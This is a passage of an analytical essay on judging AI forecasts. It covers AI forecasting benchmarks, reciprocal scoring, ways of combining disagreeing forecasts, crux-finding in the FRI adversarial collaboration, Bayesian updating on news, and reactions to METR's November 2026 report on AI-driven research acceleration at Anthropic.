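Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the human baseline is old, and repeats the company's complaint that the benchmark leaves out teamwork and updates. It also casts doubt on whether the market questions test judgement about unusual events, since one was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. These criticisms are fair, but they show only that the benchmark can't settle whether AI matches superforecasters at their best.

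Its other objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. ForecastBench runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, Dominus gives these models a typical score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the basic models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their forecasts were slightly worse than the price itself. Copying doesn't explain Cassi's score, which is well above 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the prices.

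Good Judgment's own evidence also comes from a small sample. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, while superforecasters did better. The test began in November 2024, so it can cover little more than a dozen decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters kept their forecast at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. Moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.006 if the cut happens, and risks an infinite penalty under log scoring if it doesn't.

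AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring of 2026. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, AI systems held first place and four other places in the top ten. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares these placings to exhibition results rather than a strict contest. He works with Preseen, so this caution runs against his interest. Metaculus ran a stricter comparison in the spring, in which the AI systems could not see the humans' forecasts. Nine of the ten humans outscored every individual AI system, although the team of ten systems nearly matched the human team.

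The best AI systems seem close to top humans on questions that resolve within months, but their record covers little else. In about mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?), and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

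Causal questions are harder still. Suppose serious AI accidents become more likely after governments pass strict AI laws. The laws might cause accidents, but more plausibly governments pass them when they already expect accidents. An accurate forecast conditional on the law would then be a bad guide to whether to pass it. The institute is studying causal questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

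Nobody knows how well AI systems forecast decades ahead, because they haven't existed long enough. They have underestimated AI progress in the same way people have. Telling a system to assume that fast timelines are correct doesn't solve this, because according to the institute's experts, the system then just raises all its AI forecasts without working out the implications.

### What to look at when the record is thin

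Most people who forecast advanced AI will not have 170 resolved questions before the date of their main prediction. Their methods still give some evidence of how reliable they are, but weaker evidence than a long record would.

When forecasters publish their reasoning in advance, readers can check whether they were right for the right reasons. Steinhardt's forecast for the MATH benchmark was accurate, but his published reasoning revealed mistakes that the forecast alone would have hidden. Reasoning also leads to further predictions. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 because AI will speed up research should be able to say how much speed-up they expect in 2027 and 2028.

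The probabilities should also fit together. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A risk of 1% a year therefore becomes 63% over a century, and a 20% chance in five years becomes 67% in 25. Most people in Tetlock's study raised their numbers too little as the period grew longer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, and they were also the more accurate group. (The risk may of course change over time, but then the forecaster should explain why.)

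Admitting errors is a good sign if the forecaster also changes their method, and worth much less otherwise. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and a year later explained which assumptions he had given up, including one about how much forecasting depends on intuitive judgement. The AI Futures Project went further by publishing the size of each correction to its model. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the most accurate participants were more open-minded than the rest and spent more time deliberating and updating. These are averages across a geopolitical tournament, so they can't show that any one person is a good forecaster.

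Finally, it matters whether the forecaster gains from predicting a particular outcome or can bring that outcome about. A chief executive who predicts how much of the company's code AI will write can order engineers to use AI more. If the prediction comes true, that is evidence of control as well as foresight, so it wouldn't help much in judging the executive's forecast of unemployment.

### Have the early worriers earned trust?

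Some people took powerful AI seriously long before most experts did, and their admirers treat this as a track record. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls an article he wrote for Vox in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In it, he criticised effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, for paying so much attention to speculative risks from AI. He now thinks it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

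Matthews credits the early worriers with a shared willingness to believe that AI might be a huge deal, rather than with one precise forecast. Some of them chose their careers accordingly. He also cites more recent successes. Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions for 2025, and their errors were mostly underestimates of revenue. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and actual spending was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion.

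The best reply is that these successes mostly follow from one correct belief. Anyone who believed in 2015 that AI would advance quickly would later get many related questions right, and by the formula for correlated questions, even a long list of right answers is worth only a few independent ones. AI could also be powerful without being disastrous, and in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. The early worriers also made large mistakes, including Cotra's date of around 2050 and Yudkowsky's expectation that a new discovery would overtake existing methods.

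The reply reduces the credit they deserve but doesn't remove it. Matthews was already arguing with them in 2015, so he did not pick them out of thousands of anonymous guessers after the event. They had also put their view in writing when it was unpopular and mainstream institutions, which Matthews regrets having trusted, showed little concern. So they have earned trust on whether AI would matter, but their estimates of when it will surpass humans, or how likely it is to kill people, need separate evidence. Matthews concludes only that their wilder predictions deserve sceptical engagement instead of dismissal, and he still doesn't expect the economy to grow by 30% a year.

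### Scoring a forecast before the answer exists

FutureSearch told Scott Alexander there was a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. He couldn't wait 14 years to grade that estimate, so he asked Preseen's system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5% to 10%. Reciprocal scoring is a formal version of this kind of comparison.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. A forecaster who expects the other group to look for the truth can do no better than to look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, a choice people can expect each other to make without having arranged it.

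Forecasters who are rewarded only for agreeing with each other could settle on a wrong answer. Suppose three of them have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero to save effort, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all build careful models and answer 500 million. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses money. Karger and colleagues show that the low-effort outcomes stop being stable if everybody knows that at least one forecaster will do the work, and if careful forecasters would reach the same answer.

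The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win a lottery. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. The group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better when the researchers also scored the ranges people gave. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring, at least on short-range questions with plenty of public data.

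A second study shows the method's main weakness, which is that two groups that read the same news and reason in the same way can agree and both be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and 110,000 for 2021, when 317,000 had died by the end of September. Seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards admitted they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

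The incentive is worst for a forecaster who knows something the others don't. Suppose one superforecaster in 2022 had privately given AI a 30% chance of olympiad gold, when the group's median was 2.3%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded that person for saying 2.3%, and the group would have lost its most valuable forecast. Large teams that share information reduce this problem, because somebody else will probably find the same fact and pass it on, but they don't help if the others dismiss it.

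Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such methods in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary scores, for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The result then depends on who is on the panel. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. A forecaster rewarded for matching the specialists would therefore report a higher risk than one rewarded for matching the superforecasters, even if the two held the same view. Anyone who publishes a reciprocal forecast should state whose median the forecasters were trying to predict.

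## Weighing forecasters who disagree

Suppose two forecasters with equally good records put the chance of an event at 5% and 40%. The plain average is 22.5%. An alternative is the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.053 and 0.667, and their geometric mean is the square root of their product:

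√(0.053 × 0.667) ≈ 0.187

Dividing 0.187 by 1.187 turns these odds back into a probability of about 16%.

### Choosing an average

The plain average is correct if one of the two forecasters has the right picture of the world and you have no idea which. The true probability is then equally likely to be 5% or 40%, and the average is 22.5%.

The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense than a plain average if both forecasters reason in much the same way, but each has noticed different things or made different small errors. It also gives the same answer whether the forecasts are updated before or after they are combined. Suppose two forecasters give 5% and 40%, and then some news arrives that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Both double their odds, which moves them to 9.5% and 57.1%, and the geometric mean of those odds gives 27.3%. Combining the original forecasts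 first gives 16%, and doubling those odds also gives 27.3%. With plain averages, the updated forecasts give 33.3%, but doubling the odds of the original 22.5% average gives 36.7%. These differ because the news also makes the second forecaster more credible, and an average with fixed weights doesn't adjust for that.

The choice matters most when somebody gives a tiny probability.

| Forecasts | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
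|---|---|---|
| 5% and 40% | 22.5% | 16% |
| 5% (three times the weight) and 40% | 13.8% | 9% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% and 20% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

In the last row, one very confident person almost determines the geometric mean, and a forecast of 0% would reduce it to zero. Giving one person so much influence is reasonable only if they have strong evidence. With larger groups, the median avoids this problem, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant.

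The second row gives one forecaster extra weight for past accuracy. If we assume that one of the two has the right model, we can start with equal weights and multiply each by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The tournament's specialists gave olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and its superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the specialists would get 79% of the weight based on this question alone, and 98.5% based on all four questions about AI's abilities. But 98.5% is far too high, because the four misses had much the same cause and neither group's model was right. Counting the four as one average question lowers the weight to 74%, and even that applies only to questions about benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for favoring either group's forecasts of AGI, so roughly equal weights are a sensible default for AGI questions.

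### What an average can hide

A forecast of 22.5% could come from one person who is unsure or from averaging two people who are fairly sure of incompatible things. Averaging dates can hide the same kind of disagreement. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2029 because current methods need only more computing power, and another expects it in 2060 because those methods must be replaced, the average falls in the mid-2040s. A government that planned for that date would be about 15 years late if the first forecaster was right and 15 years early if the second was. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to work out which model of technological change lies behind each forecast, and to test their plans against several models instead of one averaged date.

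Keeping the forecasts separate, rather than recording only their average, also lets you reweight the forecasters after events test them. Suppose the forecaster who said 5% gives AI a 10% chance of reliably completing month-long projects by the end of 2027, and the one who said 40% gives it a 70% chance. If AI does it, the second forecaster's share of the weight rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the combined forecast rises from 22.5% to 35.6%. If AI doesn't, the share falls to 25% and the combined forecast to 13.8%. These figures assume that neither forecaster changes their original number.

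### Ten forecasters who read the same sources

Two forecasters who agree may together have more information than either does alone, or they may have the same information. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and two people have each raised their forecast to 20% after each seeing one piece of evidence. That evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. If both saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 20%. If they saw independent evidence, each piece should multiply the odds by 2.25, which gives a combined forecast of 36%, whereas averaging the two forecasts would give 20%.

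The formula for correlated questions also works for correlated forecasters. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the ten are worth about 1.8 independent forecasters, and a thousand such forecasters would be worth only about two. An eleventh person with equally large but independent errors should get about 35% of the weight, though a plain average would give them 9%.

AI forecasters share a lot of evidence. The LEAP panel's three groups, for example, all gave forecasts for METR's time horizon that were close to METR's own published trend. Surveys, prediction markets and computing models also seem less independent than Sarma and colleagues take them to be, since the researchers who answer surveys and the people who use prediction sites see the same new AI models and can read the same reports. Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in the three methods' shared move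 towards earlier dates because they consider the methods independent. It helps to ask each forecaster which two or three pieces of evidence moved them most, and then count how many different pieces they name between them.

### Looking for the crux

A crux is a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together. Asking how each person reached their number can reveal one. Suppose the forecaster who said 40% sees an 80% chance that AI will do all of a company's coding by 2028, a 50% chance that the event will follow if it does, and no chance otherwise. The forecaster who said 5% might put 70% and 7% into the same two steps. They disagree mainly about what would follow the automation of coding, so coding benchmarks won't settle their argument. The post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, on the forum LessWrong, recommends putting one's own numbers into another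 person's model, as the second forecaster does here. It argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and that a list of separate questions can miss this.

The Forecasting Research Institute searched for cruxes more systematically in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about it. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

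Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. In regular video calls, pairs from opposite sides summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

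The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and how high they would consider the risk of catastrophe if that answer proved correct.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. In the pair the institute used to represent the typical disagreement, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the worried participant put it at 22.9%.

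| | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic thought evaluators had a 15% chance of finding these abilities, and the worried participant said 31.5%. The institute combined these using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22%, and calculated that the gap would shrink to about 21.5 points on average. (The rounded figures in the table give 21.7.) So one of the best questions they found would remove about 5% of the disagreement. Most of that reduction would come from the worried participant becoming less worried if years passed without a discovery. If evaluators did find the abilities, the two would disagree more.

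Finding a much better question would have been surprising. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If two people know of a question that will soon settle their argument, they must already disagree about its answer, and that disagreement would still need explaining.

Some popular topics were not cruxes. Learning whether American growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, for example, wouldn't have changed the median forecast of catastrophe in either group. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and well-known AI safety researchers for the worried participants. This is another reason not to count 11 like-minded people as 11 independent sources.

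The remaining disagreement was mostly about the longer term. Both groups thought that AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant intellectual work would probably arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the worried group expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

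These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. No measurement due by 2030 would show which starting point is better.

The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% are not estimates of what experts in general believe. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later reported the study in a peer-reviewed journal. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects can also leave beliefs unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported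 that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Choosing questions that will teach us something

A good crux is a question whose answer could change someone's mind and has a reasonable chance of doing so. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will do most remote office work by 2032, and considers three questions that will resolve by the end of 2027.

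| Question | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Expected move | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI reliably complete month-long software projects? | 40% | 48% | 18% | 14.4 points | 8% |
| Does a leading AI company replace all its researchers with AI? | 5% | 60% | 28.4% | 3 points | 2% |
| Does a new model top a popular leaderboard? | 50% | 32% | 28% | 2 points | 0.2% |

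The expected move for the first question is the 18-point rise times 40% plus the 12-point fall times 60%. Weighted by the same probabilities, the two possible beliefs must also average to the present one (0.4 × 48% + 0.6 × 18% = 30%). If they don't, the forecaster has made a mistake. The second question would produce the most dramatic headline, but the answer is so likely to be "no" that the forecaster would probably learn little from it.

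The last column uses the log penalty. A forecaster at 30% expects a penalty of 0.611. Learning the answer to the first question lowers that by 8%, to 0.560. The Forecasting Research Institute measures questions this way because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a way to find questions that score well on this measure. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event, often for 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would change that estimate substantially. Assuming that event had happened, they then named a later one, often for 2050, and so on. The result is a tree in which each branch shows how the forecast would change.

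The researchers turned the trees into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative they were. On average, the questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, removed about 6% of the raters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

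The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, since their users didn't write those questions to learn about extinction. There were also only eight raters, and some of their forecasts were snap judgements. But anyone can use the basic method by hand, and it would improve many arguments about AI timelines that now centre on whichever benchmark is in the news.

### What to watch until 2028

Similar questions can separate fast and slow views of the transition. Few forecasters have given numbers for all the observations below, so the entries for adoption and employment are rough translations of each side's arguments. All entries refer to the end of 2028.

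| Observation | Fast view | Slow view | Data that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | At least two working weeks, perhaps several years | Less than a working day | New tests with tasks long enough for the best systems to fail, and records of real work inside companies |
| Speed-up of AI research | Coding about 20 times as fast, and research several times as fast | Coding much faster, but AI progress less than twice as fast | Trials that randomly assign work with and without AI, and yearly gains from better training methods |
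| Growth in total factor productivity | At least 2% a year | About 1% a year, with AI adding less than 0.1 points | Several years of figures that compare industries by how much they use AI |
| Adoption by firms | AI runs whole processes at many large firms and plays a part in over a quarter of working hours | Most firms use AI, but for separate tasks and in under a tenth of working hours | Surveys of hours and finished work, not of whether a firm uses AI |
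| Employment | Jobs exposed to AI disappear at all ages, and unemployment passes 6% | The losses stay mostly among young workers, and unemployment stays in its usual range | Payroll records linked to how much each firm uses AI |

The fast column's task lengths start from the 3.1-hour horizon in May 2026. Doubling every 196 days would raise it to about 95 hours by the end of 2028, and doubling every 89 days to almost three working years. The slow column uses the LEAP experts' median forecast that AI would not reach eight hours until 2030. This row will probably be the first to have a clear answer, provided somebody pays for longer tests. Sarma and colleagues would also check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar kinds of problems, because a longer horizon on familiar tasks could reflect practice on similar ones.

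The figure of 20 for coding comes from Kokotajlo's simplified uplift model, and the slow column follows Greenblatt's view that faster coding speeds up AI progress much less. Asking staff how much faster they feel won't settle which is right, because developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The companies hold the best data, such as logs of code changes and research projects, and Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing these with regulators or independent evaluators. They also warn that automating more research may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, so it is important to measure the results as well as the amount of work AI does.

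Productivity will probably be the least informative measure by 2028, because firms may spend years retraining staff and reorganising work before any gain appears in the statistics, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The fast figure is the median economist's forecast for 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, and the slow one is based on Acemoglu's estimate. Weak growth in 2028 would fit both views, while several years of growth above 2% would be hard to reconcile with the slow view.

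The five observations may support different sides. If AI completes month-long tasks and research speeds up, but adoption and employment barely change, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about society even if many sceptics were wrong about the technology. Sarma and colleagues point out that some people worry most about this combination, because outsiders would see little of the progress until companies decided to release it. If employment falls sharply while AI still can't reliably finish a day's work, the cause is more likely to be a recession or high interest rates than AI.

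## How far a headline should move a forecast

Most of the questions that separate fast and slow views of the transition won't have clear answers before 2028, but news about AI arrives every day, and a forecaster has to decide how much each item should change the forecast. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the forecaster multiplies the odds of the predicted event by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the event is coming divided by its probability if it isn't.

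Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028. A company then announces that its agents can run a certain kind of experiment unaided. The forecaster thinks such an announcement had a 60% chance of coming by now if the prediction is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the forecast to 27%.

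The same numbers imply that the forecast should have dropped to 14% if the announcement hadn't come. If people raise their forecasts when news comes but never lower them when it doesn't, their forecasts will drift upwards whatever the truth is.

Suppose the forecaster reads the announcement, a newspaper story about it, and an alarmed post by a famous researcher, and also hears a podcast about it. Applying the ratio of 1.5 each time raises the forecast from 20% to 56%, although all four sources concern the same event. Five steps guard against this and similar mistakes.

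1. Write down in advance which events would change the forecast, and by how much.
2. When one of them seems to have happened, open the primary source.
3. Ask whether the forecast already expected it.
4. Estimate how probable the event was if the prediction is right, and how probable if it is wrong, then divide.
5. Count the event once, however many people report it or react to it.

People often do only half of the fourth step. An impressive demonstration may have been 95% likely if progress is fast, but if it was also 90% likely if progress is slow, it should raise a 20% probability of fast progress only to 21%. The third step matters most for anyone who forecasts from a trend. If the forecast already assumes that time horizons double every four months, another doubling on schedule is weak evidence that the trend is holding and gives no reason to expect AGI a year sooner.

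### Small steps and large swings

The best evidence for moving a forecast in small steps comes from *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2020), which analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended either to restate their first answer or to make rare, large revisions.

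Making smaller updates won't necessarily make a forecaster more accurate. The researchers found that people who made small updates owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, which left little need for large corrections. Someone who starts far from the right answer and takes small steps will stay wrong for a long time. The superforecasters of 2022 started far from it, underestimating AI on every benchmark in their tournament.

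Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test in 2021 for whether beliefs move too much. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Since a rational forecaster's possible next forecasts, q, must average to the present one, p, it follows that

average of (q − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

On average, the squared movements should therefore equal the fall in uncertainty. In the invented example about month-long software projects, a forecaster at 30% had a 40% chance of moving to 48% and a 60% chance of moving to 18%. The average squared movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.0216.

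The table applies the test to a forecaster whose successive answers to one question are 20%, 35%, 15%, 40% and 25%.

| Revision | Squared movement | Likelihood ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | 2.2 |
| 35% to 15% | 0.0400 | 0.33 |
| 15% to 40% | 0.0625 | 3.8 |
| 40% to 25% | 0.0225 | 0.5 |

The movements add up to 0.1475, but uncertainty rose from 0.16 to 0.1875. The forecaster has moved a lot and is less sure than at the start, as we would expect from somebody who overreacts to each headline.

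A rational person could also make these swings after four strong pieces of evidence that happened to conflict. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 57% chance of ever reaching 35%, since otherwise the average of the later forecasts would exceed 20%. The same reasoning applied to all four swings gives a limit of about 13%. Up to one rational forecaster in eight could therefore produce swings at least this wide, so we need to run the test on dozens of questions before we can conclude much about a person. With a single series, it is more useful to look at the last column and ask whether anything happened that was really 3.8 times as likely on one view as on the other.

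### Later dates, then earlier ones

Two events in the summer of 2025 made slower progress look more likely. In July, METR published its trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI than without it. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a leap.

The trial justified a real but limited change in forecasts. It was a randomised experiment, and it cast doubt on the reliability of developers' own estimates of uplift. But it had only 16 developers, who mostly worked on large projects they already knew well, using tools from early 2025. GPT-5 justified a smaller change, because METR's measurements at the time put it close to the existing trend. It was mainly evidence against forecasts that had assumed a jump.

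By the end of the year Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to around 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes him saying that things "seem to be going somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. It also reports that the AI Futures Project's new model put superintelligence in 2034, a delay of about three years. Much of that delay came from repairs to the model. The repairs gave the group good reason to change its dates, but a reader who had never relied on the old model had no reason to move their own forecast by three years because of them.

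About three months later the group reversed direction.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Previous median | New median | Revised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | April 2030 | September 2032 | March 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | 2032 | Mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | November 2026 |

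AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April revisions. METR's new version of its time horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

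Opus 4.6 thus affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways, through its measured time horizon and through his impression of the model. This is legitimate if using the model taught him something METR's measurement didn't capture, such as how useful a given horizon is in practice. But if he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he counted the same evidence twice.

The group's other reasons were more independent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, so customers outside the laboratories were paying for the new abilities. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. It argued that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would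 arrive by then, so the fact that some people there did expect it was at least some evidence in favour.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already noted a possible faster trend, with horizons doubling every three to five months since 2024, but this rested on only six data points. A forecaster who had written down then how many more models would have to fit the faster trend to justify changing the forecast could have changed it without waiting for the new version.

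Metaculus users went the other way, moving their median 29 months later between early 2025 and March 2026. A little over a year of that shift could have happened without any news, because if an event has the same chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet, its median date moves a year later for each year that passes without it. The Metaculus question also requires a robot to assemble a model car from instructions, so better coding agents bring it closer only indirectly. The users may have underreacted as well, but we can't conclude from their later date and Kokotajlo's earlier one that they and Kokotajlo interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways.

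### The METR report of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the evidence that moved forecasts most that year. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic and had interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

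The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

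METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If progress is twice as fast and the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further gains within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

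Reading the source changes what a reader learns from the headline. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the newest internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. It also relays two reasons the index might exaggerate the acceleration. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

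A notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the report's most serious limitation, which is that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

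Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's word, which is fairly credible. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the models for the work, and it could publish its main conclusions. Its staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. But an outsider can't tell whether the hidden evidence would persuade someone with different assumptions, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

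In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July, though it agreed that their risk of causing catastrophe was low. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in public and in private that August. In public, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

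### One report and many reactions

Within days, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They named METR's report as their biggest single source. Lifland says he moved his own forecast from about 2030 to 2027, in an account quoted by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The forecasters calculate that if METR's central estimates are right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

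We can roughly estimate how much of Lifland's change the doubled pace can explain. We take his old median as mid-2030, about 3.65 years after METR's report, and assume that the remaining progress now happens at a constant higher speed.

| Pace compared with the old rate | New date |
|---|---|
| 1.3x | August 2029 |
| 1.4x | June 2029 |
| 2x | September 2028 |
| 3x | January 2028 |

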